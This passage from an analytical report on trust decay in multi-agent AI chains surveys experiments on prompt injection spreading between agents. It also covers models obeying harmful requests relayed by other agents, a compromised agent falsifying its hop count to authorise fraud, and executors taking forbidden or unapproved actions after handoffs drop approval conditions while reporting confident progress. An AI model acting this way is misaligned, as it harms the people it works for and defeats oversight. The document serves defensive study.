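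Most systems probably have both kinds of risk. If there is a 4 per cent chance of a shared failure and each hop adds a separate 1 per cent risk, then q is 0.96 × 0.99ⁿ, or about 0.87 after ten hops. A builder who observed only the first hop would see a risk of about 5 per cent, and applying that at every hop would put q at 0.60 after ten hops. The better rule here would reduce trust once at the start and then very slightly at each later hop. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that adding agents to a large group that shares a model doesn't dilute the common risk, which can be reduced only by prevention or by relying less on the shared model.

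However, the agents must share the trigger as well as the flaw for the risk to count only once. If each agent reads different documents, each set gives an attacker another chance to exploit the same flaw, so the risk grows with each hop as before.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested how often two agents in a chain fail on the same task. Both agents ran on the same Mistral model, and the first handed its work to the second. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether each agent had met its requirements. Over 6,000 tasks, the first agent failed on 39.4 per cent and the second on 37.2 per cent. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have succeeded on about 38 per cent of tasks, but both succeeded on about 60 per cent. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90 per cent of the time.

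Some of this overlap could have arisen because the second agent received bad work from the first. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a strong overlap in other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's output. These were ordinary failures by a fairly small model rather than attacks, so the percentages don't apply to prompt injection. The results do show that multiplying the agents' success rates can make a chain look much riskier than it is.

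Longer sequences show a similar gap. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models attempt chains of up to 20 connected tasks using other programs' interfaces. Based on each model's success on the individual tasks, the product formula predicted that 41.4 per cent of the 20-task chains would succeed. The actual rate was 74.4 per cent, excluding two sets of tasks that no model completed at that length. For two-task chains, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical.

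The scoring explains part of the difference, because Wan and colleagues checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. They think the rest arises because a model that can handle the early tasks in a given setting can usually handle the later ones. A single agent carried out each chain, so the experiment tests the mathematics of long sequences rather than the safety of handoffs.

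Bhardwaj and colleagues use a standard result in probability to set limits on q without assuming anything about how failures are related. With ten hops and a 5 per cent risk at each, q must lie between 0.50, if no two agents are ever compromised on the same occasion, and 0.95, if they are always compromised together. If failures are independent, q is 0.60, much nearer the lower limit. With 20 hops the range is 0 to 0.95, which is too wide to help anyone choose a decay factor. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the compounding formula for a chain of agents under attack, and describes it as a coarse upper bound on the risk that holds only under its assumptions, "not a universal law".

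Risk can also grow faster than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. Accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. The problem also might not spread far along a chain of agents, since a subagent that receives only a short message doesn't see its caller's history of errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, suggests that long runs also go wrong sooner than a constant risk per step would imply because agents are poor at noticing and undoing early errors.

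The risk is rarely the same at every hop. In the accounts chain, only the reconciler reads documents that outsiders wrote, so nearly all the danger of prompt injection arises there. Suppose the orchestrator and the planner each have a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise, and the reconciler a 5 per cent chance. The instruction that reaches the posting agent is then authentic about 94.8 per cent of the time. A uniform decay factor would reduce the planner's and the reconciler's latitude before any serious risk arose, and would keep reducing it at later hops where agents read nothing from outside. Discounting only what the reconciler sends would fit the risk better and wouldn't need a decay rule. The compounding argument supports the same discount at every hop only when the builder can't tell which hops are riskier.

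### Extra hops that make a chain safer

Some agents are added to a chain to check the others. Suppose an instruction has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, and the builder adds a reviewer that catches 80 per cent of compromised instructions but is compromised 1 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 instructions, the reviewer is compromised on 100, and all of those go wrong. The other 9,900 include 495 that arrive compromised, of which the reviewer catches 396 and misses 99. In total, 199 bad instructions get through, or about 2 per cent, compared with 500 without the reviewer.

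The chain is now one hop longer and less than half as risky. A decay rule would still lower the next agent's latitude, for example from 0.9 to 0.81 if the reviewer sits at the second hop. If the next action needs 0.85, a builder could unblock the chain by removing the reviewer, which would make it riskier. Exempting reviewers from decay would require judging what each agent contributes, which counting hops was supposed to avoid.

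With these figures, a reviewer has to catch about 19 per cent of compromised instructions to offset the risk it adds. If it catches only 10 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 5.5 per cent, and the builder would be better off without it.

A reviewer could perform that badly if it had the same blind spots as the agent it was checking. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, when the first agent failed a task, a second agent on the same model also failed it 92 per cent of the time. They point out that when agents share weaknesses, their failures coincide, which makes a simple chain more reliable and a reviewer less useful than the product formula predicts.

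Switching the second agent to a different model reduced the overlap in failures from 90 per cent to between 74 and 79 per cent. Choosing one from another company made no consistent further difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so a builder can't measure how independent the agents are by counting suppliers.

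*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, from before language models, in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Later researchers repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

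Checks can also go in at every hop. In a simulation by Mittal, five agents in a row, each 55 per cent reliable, gave a correct result only about 5 per cent of the time. When the agents were 92 per cent reliable and a check at each hop caught half of the errors, the result was correct more than 80 per cent of the time. Much of that gain came from the better agents, which would have succeeded 66 per cent of the time without checks. The checks raised this to about 82 per cent. The simulation used assumed values rather than measurements.

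*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that, for some kinds of error, a long chain can be kept reliable by running each step several times and taking the most common answer. The number of runs needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Suppose the right answer is 50 percentage points more likely than the one plausible wrong answer, and the builder wants at most a 1 per cent chance of failure over the whole chain. The paper's formula then gives 56 runs per step for a ten-step chain and 61 for a 20-step chain. But the method works only if the right answer is the most likely one, so it would fail against a hidden instruction that fools the model nearly every time.

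If agents can repair an instruction as well as damage it, the probability q that it is genuine may stop falling. Suppose each hop has a 1 per cent chance of replacing a genuine instruction and a 10 per cent chance of restoring a false one, because the agent goes back to the manager's original request. As the chain grows, q levels off at about 0.91, but a decay rule would keep reducing latitude towards zero.

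Agents don't seem to correct errors much on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A builder who wants agents to correct earlier errors would therefore have to design the chain to support it, for example by giving the posting agent the manager's original message.

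### Relying on agents to count the hops

Decay also needs an accurate hop count, and a compromised agent has a reason to falsify it. Suppose each agent tells the next how many hops it is from the orchestrator. The reconciler is two hops away, but an attacker has taken it over and it reports zero. The posting agent concludes that it is one hop away instead of three, so it gives itself a latitude of 0.9 instead of 0.729. That is above the finance department's threshold of 0.8, so the agent pays the fraudster.

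Passing along the latitude figure instead of the hop count would leave the same vulnerability. Depth limits and ceilings are just as vulnerable if agents report their own position or authority, which is a reason to keep the count outside the agents' control under any of these rules. OpenAI's position-based names and Asor's signed tokens could both provide such a count.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a record for chains with no central controller. Each agent signs the task it passes on, which exposes impersonation and later changes to the message. Signatures alone don't show how one handoff led to the next, so the design also ties each task cryptographically to the one before it. An auditor can then reconstruct the chain and see which agent made each decision. This record would make it much harder for a compromised reconciler to hide the two hops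 behind it. The reconciler could still sign a fraudulent instruction in its own name, and the posting agent would receive that instruction with a correct hop count.

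## Experiments on hostile instructions passing between agents

The compounding formula assumes that every hop adds the same new risk of compromise, and that a compromised instruction stays compromised. Researchers have mostly tested the second assumption, by planting one attack, letting agents pass work along, and counting how many hops the attack survives. Attacks that reach each new agent intact tend to weaken slowly and fairly steadily, while attacks that agents have to reproduce themselves usually die out within a few hops. Models differ widely in how readily they pass an attack on.

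### How far one poisoned document travels

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers simulated 36 small groups, such as a support team or friends planning a party, in which 3 to 12 people each had their own AI assistant. The assistants read and wrote documents that their users shared, and each kept notes in a private memory, but they couldn't message one another. The researchers put a hostile instruction in one document and ran every simulation twice with each of four models.

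An assistant counted as infected if its memory kept the attacker's goal, which ranged from a preference for a soft drink to running the attacker's software. Hop 1 is an infection from the original document, hop 2 is an infection from a document written by an assistant infected at hop 1, and so on. In the main version of the experiment, a service outside the group restored a clean copy of the attack at every hop. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack reached each hop.

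| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Simple fit, per hop | Corrected fit, per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The simple fit is the constant rate that would lead from the hop 1 figure to the hop 4 figure. It makes the attack look weaker than it was because every model shows its steepest drop between hops 3 and 4, largely because the simulations were ending. In 65 of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs, the attack ran out of time or clean assistants. The corrected fit is the researchers' estimate, which allows for this.

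With that correction, a constant rate describes the results reasonably well. It predicts that 89 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains and 64 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B chains would still be carrying the attack at hop 7. A separate estimate that doesn't assume a constant rate gives 85 and 73 per cent. But no single rate applies to AI agents in general. The share of chains still carrying the attack halves every two hops with GPT-5.6 Luna and hardly falls with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

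These rates are also too high for a straight chain. A run counted as reaching the next hop if the attack infected any one of several assistants, whereas the reconciler in the accounts chain hands its work to one agent. Two other measurements from the study give a rough figure for a single handoff. Infected assistants running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the attacker's goal into about 85 per cent of the documents they wrote, and those running GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. Clean assistants that read such a document then adopted the goal between 69 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 100 per cent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the probability that the attack passes through one handoff, which is about 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

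These results do not measure how often an ordinary chain would meet such an attack. The researchers refined the attack separately for each model until it could reach a second hop, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. More dangerous goals also spread less well. When every goal threatened security, the attack reached hop 4 in 8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna runs and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs.

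### Attacks that agents have to reproduce

The researchers also tested a version with no outside service, using a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Here the assistants had to write the attack out again from memory. It reached hop 1 in 38 per cent of runs, hop 2 in 30 per cent, hop 3 in 12 per cent and hop 4 in 5 per cent.

The survival rate doesn't look constant across hops. About 79 per cent of the attacks that reached hop 1 went on to hop 2, but only about 40 per cent survived each of the next two hops. The researchers' corrected fit is 0.73 per hop, with a wide margin of error (0.60 to 0.85). Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the attack out rather than garbling it. Infected assistants omitted it from 32 per cent of their documents at the first hop and from about 65 per cent at the next two, although the figure for the last hop rests on very few documents.

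The outside service may explain only part of the difference between the two versions. The model was also different, and the count was stricter because an assistant had to keep both the attack's goal and its means of spreading.

*AgentWorm* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it tested both kinds of attack in one set of experiments, with a maximum of five hops. Attacks passed on as intact copies lasted more than four hops on average. Attacks that agents had to reword passed each hop 74 per cent of the time and lasted three hops on average.

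*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks for up to ten hops. Agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an attack could continue only through files they had saved. The first infected agent passed the attack on in 61 per cent of meetings. From the second hop onwards, the rate stayed roughly level at about half. At these rates, an attack that follows a single chain of agents reaches the third new agent only about 15 per cent of the time.

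Most of these attacks spread as exact copies, and Papadopoulos and colleagues say this kept the rate steady. When they tried to spread beliefs rather than actions, some messages kept infecting new agents just as often, but their content became milder. One that began as a case for American dominance ended up as a remark about the agents' dependence on their computer hardware. Counting infections therefore overstates how much of the attacker's purpose is preserved.

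The choice of model mattered more than the number of hops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all infections, a larger reduction than any plausible decay factor would produce in one hop.

### Steps inside one agent

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, reports a much steeper fall, but the experiment tested a single agent using a series of tools. "Depth" was the position of the tool whose output contained the attack. With 20 trials at each depth, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 60 per cent of trials at depth 1, 20 per cent at depth 2, 10 per cent at depth 3, and never at depths 4 and 5. Because nothing passed from one agent to another, the result doesn't show how risk changes along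 a chain of agents.

Most of the fall occurred because the agent finished its task before it reached the attack. Every task needed only three steps, so depths 4 and 5 lay beyond the end of the normal sequence. In trials where the agent did reach the attack, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at depth 1, 4 of 7 at depth 2 and 2 of 7 at depth 3. These results suggest a decline, but there are too few trials to establish one. The two models are also small and old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the attack at any depth.

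*SynChain* (2026) also deals with steps inside one agent, which operates a computer. Attacks succeeded about 98 per cent of the time when they needed one subtask and rarely when they needed more than three. The paper explains this drop with a constant survival rate per step, but it assumes that rate to simplify the mathematics and doesn't derive it from the results.

### When another agent asks

Both the ceiling rule and the decay rule assume that a subagent gives its caller no more latitude than it would give the person at the start of the chain. Some models don't behave that way. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models to install malicious software, first through a user's message and then through a request from another agent. They used six prompts for each model, with up to three attempts per prompt. The table shows how many of the six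 prompts worked on the models with the largest changes and on two with smaller changes.

| Model | Request from a user | Request from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 |

Seven other models showed no change, and four became slightly less compliant. Across all 18, the success rate rose from 74 to 81 per cent. Lupinacci and colleagues emphasise two other figures, 94.4 and 100 per cent, but for these they counted a model as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. The overall rise is modest, but it is concentrated in the models that had been best at refusing users. This is worrying because a builder might choose those models for their caution.

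In the notation used earlier, a model that refuses a user but obeys an agent has L(1) greater than L(0), so it breaks the ceiling rule even if its permissions are set correctly. Limiting permissions did help in one further test. When the receiving agent had only a simple network-testing tool, none of the three models tested ran the malicious command another agent sent, but they ran it when given a different tool with more options.

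Trust in other agents may not explain the whole effect. The user's message contained obvious pressure to act, while the calling agent usually passed on only the command, which may have looked less suspicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate these influences by comparing 30 harmful tasks requested directly or through a planning agent. With the planning agent, compliance rose from 9 to 38 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 36 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat, but fell from 43 to 31 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 18 to 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

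Compliance depended partly on the planner. GPT-4o-mini complied 6 per cent of the time when a Claude planner refused the task and 79 per cent of the time when the planner wrote out steps. The planner may, however, have written steps for the tasks that looked more innocent. Presenting harmful tasks as routine work also raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points in three of the four models, even with no other agent involved.

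The closest test of the ceiling rule gave an agent a planner's steps either as a user's message or as a task the planner had approved. When the planner and the receiving agent were the same model, presenting the steps as an approved task raised compliance by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini, 21 for DeepSeek-Chat and 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Haiku 4.5, compliance fell by 6 points, which could be chance. A language model judged compliance, and two others that rechecked a sample were stricter, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

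When Liu and colleagues used one sentence to tell the receiving agent to evaluate tasks independently, instead of saying that the planner had approved them, compliance fell from 60 to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 60 to 23 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat. This instruction reduces the agent's latitude, but the reduction doesn't grow with each hop, because an agent at the third hop can have the same instruction as an agent at the first. The test covered only harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how much such an instruction would obstruct legitimate work.

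Rank can have a similar effect. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role were more likely to comply with unsafe requests from a higher-status agent. Subagents are usually in the lower-status role.

Some evidence suggests that a lower trust figure changes what agents do, which must be true for a decay rule to work through the model's own judgement. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents disclosed more information that they should have withheld as the trust level between them rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. In some scenarios they never disclosed such information at 0.5 and always did at 0.9. The study didn't test smaller steps, such as the fall from 0.81 to 0.729 between the reconciler and the posting agent.

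### Where the attack enters the chain

Suppose an attack reaches the orchestrator, at the top of the accounts chain, and survives each handoff half the time. The planner receives it in 50 per cent of cases, the reconciler in 25 per cent and the posting agent in 12.5 per cent. A decay rule therefore trusts the posting agent least, even though it is the least likely to have received the attack. The posting agent can do the most damage, but a high threshold for payments already allows for that. If the attack is instead copied intact and nearly always survives the handoffs, the risk is about the same at every hop, so there is still no reason to reduce trust at each one.

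Attacks can also get past an agent without leaving a trace in it. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), researchers contaminated only the planner in a chain of four agents. The contamination reached the final output in 75 per cent of runs. It showed up in all four agents in 39 per cent of runs, while in the other 36 per cent at least one agent before the last looked clean. The contamination could also spread through records that the agents shared. Checks at every handoff cut the share of contaminated final outputs to 4 per cent.

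The case for decay is stronger if new attacks can enter at every hop. None of these experiments measured that risk, since each began with attacks the researchers had planted, but their results do affect the calculation. If each hop carries a 1 per cent chance of a new compromise, and an agent that drops a hostile instruction returns to the genuine one, the share of compromised instructions levels off at about 6 per cent when attacks survive 85 per cent of handoffs, and at about 1.4 per cent when they survive 30 per cent. Under the compounding formula, the share would be nearly 10 per cent after ten hops and still rising. Assuming that agents return to the genuine instruction is reasonable when an attack is added to a real task, as in the document experiments, but not when it has replaced the task.

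An attack that enters near the end of a chain has few handoffs in which to fade. If a fraudulent invoice deceives the reconciler, the attack needs to survive only one handoff to reach the posting agent. That handoff is equally dangerous whether the reconciler is two hops from the manager or twelve, but a decay factor of 0.9 would give the posting agent a latitude of 0.729 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. The number of hops since an agent last read something from outside would be a better guide to this risk, and it is one in both chains.

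## Experiments on instructions reworded from agent to agent

An instruction can also go wrong without an attacker, because each agent puts it into its own words. Psychologists have studied this in people since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), by passing material from person to person and seeing what survives. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues applied the method to language models in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (February 2025), and found that a text becomes more distorted as models repeatedly translate it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI systems should act on people's behalf, warns that deeper delegation leaves more room for compressed context and misread permissions. If every restatement loses some meaning, later agents should perhaps trust their instructions less.

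### Copying facts down a chain

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured the loss at each hop. Each trial began with a brief for a job such as a software migration. The brief contained twelve invented facts, including names, deadlines, quantities, the order of certain steps and prohibitions. One agent read the brief and wrote it out in full. The next agent saw only that version and wrote out its own, and so on for six hops. To score a message, Zeng had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer a question about each fact from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the facts used to write the brief.

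Zeng tried five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to copy every name and number exactly, a form with six fixed headings (one of them for prohibitions), three-part statements, and a list of labelled values. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash also passed on the messages, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived six hops in every format. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief into the format. The labelled list, for example, lost 2.7 per cent at the first hop and almost nothing after that. Free prose kept drifting, but by only 0.4 percentage points, and prose with the copying instruction kept every fact. A decay rule would reduce trust by the same proportion at all six hops.

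*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes a 3 per cent loss per hop, which would leave 83.3 per cent after six hops. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept far more than that. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on one home graphics card, kept only 61 to 82 per cent. The table shows Qwen's results for four formats, and the last column gives the average proportion of facts it kept at each hop after the first.

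| Format, with the small model | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Kept per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with an instruction to be exact | 96% | 82% | 0.968 |
| Form with six fixed headings | 80% | 75% | 0.988 |
| Three-part statements | 82% | 61% | 0.943 |
| List of labelled values | 77% | 62% | 0.960 |

With these rates as decay factors and an action threshold of 0.8, a chain could run for 3 hops with three-part statements and 18 with the fixed form, even though the model and the briefs were the same. The small model filled in the fixed form badly but then preserved what it had written. Zeng suggests that the headings gave each fact a permanent place, though the test included no other format of this kind.

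The gap between the two models was larger than the gap between most formats. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports a similar result from a test with planted falsehoods. Delegating to a subagent weaker than its caller added errors, but delegating to one as strong as its caller did not.

Even at a score of 97.3 per cent, the loss can be serious. With twelve facts to a brief, the average message lacks 0.32 of a fact. If each loss falls in a different message, about a third of the chains have lost a fact, which might be the brief's only prohibition.

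Zeng also checked whether agents repair mistakes. Halfway along chains of the small model, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one. Three hops later the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, with no detectable harm to the other eleven facts. No agent could have worked out the right name from the message, so the test doesn't cover errors that a careful reader might spot. But if the planner in the accounts chain writes $200,000 instead of $20,000, later agents will probably copy the wrong figure, making the instruction about as unreliable at the second hop as at the tenth.

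Extra work had little effect on the share of facts that survived, at least for the strong model. When each agent first had to explain which item was most urgent, its output grew by 24 to 53 per cent, but that share changed by less than two percentage points.

All of Zeng's agents had instructions to pass on the complete brief, and such instructions matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that simulate societies with language models, repeated an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents relayed a message. The original prompts told the agents to relay it "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version that asked for inaccuracy, though this doesn't prove that the two were the same. A builder can easily add such a phrase to every agent's prompt.

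### Chains that transform the message

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, found a far steeper loss. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Working alone, the model got 90.7 per cent right. Chains of two, three and five agents got 41.2, 43.5 and 22.5 per cent right, the last slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, accuracy fell from 89.9 per cent alone to 37.0 per cent with three agents.

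The prompts explain most of this. The first agent was told to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. The later agents never saw the question, so the last one had to choose a letter from A to D based on an essay that might not have listed the options. Zeng distinguishes relaying content, where an agent has to reproduce what it received, from transforming it, where the agent has to turn it into something else. On that account, a collapse happens only when the model is weak or the agent has to transform the content.

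Real chains both transform instructions and relay them. In the accounts chain, the planner's job is to turn "close the month's accounts" into a list of steps, but it should pass on "hold anything above $20,000" unchanged. Problems start when an agent treats a condition as something to rework into its own plan.

Even in Ao and colleagues' experiment, the damage didn't build up evenly. Accuracy fell by 49.5 percentage points at the first handoff and didn't measurably fall at the second. On a subset of 50 questions, chains of three agents got 58.1 per cent right when they passed on prose and 75.2 per cent when they passed on a probability for each of the four options. This wasn't a pure test of format, since writing down those probabilities comes close to answering the question. But *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) also reports that structured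 handoffs raised accuracy, and that chains without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model.

Ao and colleagues proved a result that clarifies what a hop can cost. Let Y be the right answer, M₀ the information available at the start, and Mₖ the message after k hops. Suppose that no agent looks anything up and that the last agent makes the best possible use of what it receives. With a standard logarithmic measure of error, the total loss after n hops is

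I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; Mₙ₋₁ | Mₙ).

Each term is the information about the right answer lost between one message and the next. No term can be negative, so rewording alone never improves an instruction. A term is zero if the message is copied faithfully. A decay rule with a single factor fits only if the terms are similar in size, which they were not in either experiment.

The same analysis led Ao and colleagues to reject rules that require human review after a fixed number of stages. They recommend comparing the expected loss from acting on the available information with the cost of a review, much like the earlier comparison of (1 − q) × H with C. An instruction may be clear and low-risk after many stages or unclear after only a few.

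### What agents learn on the way

Agents also have to pass on what they discover while working. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes a subagent that couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website because the site barred automated visitors. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending it back to the same page.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this knowledge survives a chain of summaries. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine with dials and lamps that stops for good if the player presses a button too late. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds in a world and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That was enough space, because each world's designer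 had written all its rules in 300 characters or fewer, and every model did well after reading them.

All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent on its fourth round. For the other two, it matched the single agent's second or third round.

Liu then added two more kinds of chain to separate three possible causes. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds. In the other, each new agent still got a 300-character note, but the agent writing it could consult the complete record. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where its chain lost the most.

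| What the next round starts from | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The same agent's memory of every round | 4.24 |
| A new agent with the complete record | 4.29 |
| A short note written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| A short note written from the last note and one round | 1.65 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points. Changing the agent accounts for −0.05, effectively nothing. Summarising once accounts for 0.82, and summarising summaries for 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total. Summarising summaries accounted for 82 per cent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.64 points, and writing each note from the complete record recovered 0.39 of them.

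This is the best experimental support for the claim that repeated restatement does harm, but it fits poorly with per-hop decay. The handoff itself did no harm, so the number of handoffs is the wrong basis for reducing trust. The chains also kept improving to the end, because each agent added a little to what it received. The eighth agent had the most information, yet a decay factor of 0.9 would give it a latitude of about 0.48, the lowest in the chain.

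Scores barely moved when Liu asked the writers to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out. Raising the note limit to 1,500 characters lifted the score on the same ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because there was room for observations as well as conclusions. These agents were working out rules rather than obeying a person, so the figures don't carry over to lost instructions. In the accounts chain, they apply more to what the reconciler learns about a disputed invoice than to what the manager said at the start.

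### Requirements that turn into remarks

An instruction that loses a condition becomes broader, and the next agent may see nothing wrong, whereas losing a detail such as a supplier's address usually makes an instruction harder to carry out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied the loss of conditions in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Every run involved a blocker, a condition that someone had to satisfy before an agent could act. In one task, an agent had to send a summary to an outside vendor, but the security team hadn't approved it.

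In every run, a reviewer with all the facts correctly identified the blocker. The model then wrote a handoff. An executor that couldn't see the company's policy read the handoff and chose an action. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff dropped it or no longer presented it as something that had to happen first. The table gives the main results.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Deactivated | Forbidden action taken |
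|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it but kept a set structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Summarised it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Summarising over several hops damaged the message most. But leaving the approval for the next agent to sort out, without naming anyone responsible, led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions as summarising did, after only one handoff.

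In a second comparison, with 48 runs in each group, Sun and colleagues found no forbidden actions after a light summary over one hop. Forbidden actions occurred in 54.2 per cent of runs after an ordinary handoff over two hops and in 83.3 per cent after a compressed one over three. The rate with four hops was 79.2 per cent, which was not clearly different from the rate with three. The longer chains also used looser formats, and those with three or four hops included messages suggesting that everyone had agreed to deliver. A single model response simulated all the intermediate steps. The rise from one hop to three would support decay if the hops caused it, but it could also come from the format or the pressure.

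The handoff often still mentioned the blocker. One handoff described the missing approval as "a formality that will be completed after", and the executor noted the gap but asked to send the summary anyway. In the accounts chain, "hold anything above $20,000" might become "the manager likes to look at larger invoices". A relay fidelity test that only checked for mentions of the manager and the invoices would find both, but the instruction would no longer stop a payment. Zeng's test might miss some of these losses because its questions cover separate facts.

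The choice of model also mattered. Averaged over all the handoffs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the forbidden action in 58.3 per cent of runs when it reasoned first, and GPT-5.4-mini never did. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes two models that received the same summary of a moderation task, which no longer included a prohibition on suspending accounts. One asked for approval, and the other suspended five accounts at once. In the paper's cases, the agents kept reporting their progress confidently and gave no sign that anything was missing.

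Summaries can also add restrictions and approvals that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined summaries that agents wrote for their successors. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries from two models, and unsupported approvals in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. In a set of 120 runs, replacing unsupported approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. A decay rule might help against an unsupported approval, but it would make an unsupported restriction worse, because the restriction would already be making the agent stop too often.

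### Lower latitude or the original wording

Sun and colleagues also tested two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of which had lost their blocker. They ran each handoff twice. Without a remedy, executors took the forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. Restoring the full description of the blocker reduced this to zero and raised the share of executors that recognised the blocker from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent. Leaving the handoff unchanged but telling the executor to check for visible authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent, and telling it to request a person's approval reduced them to zero.

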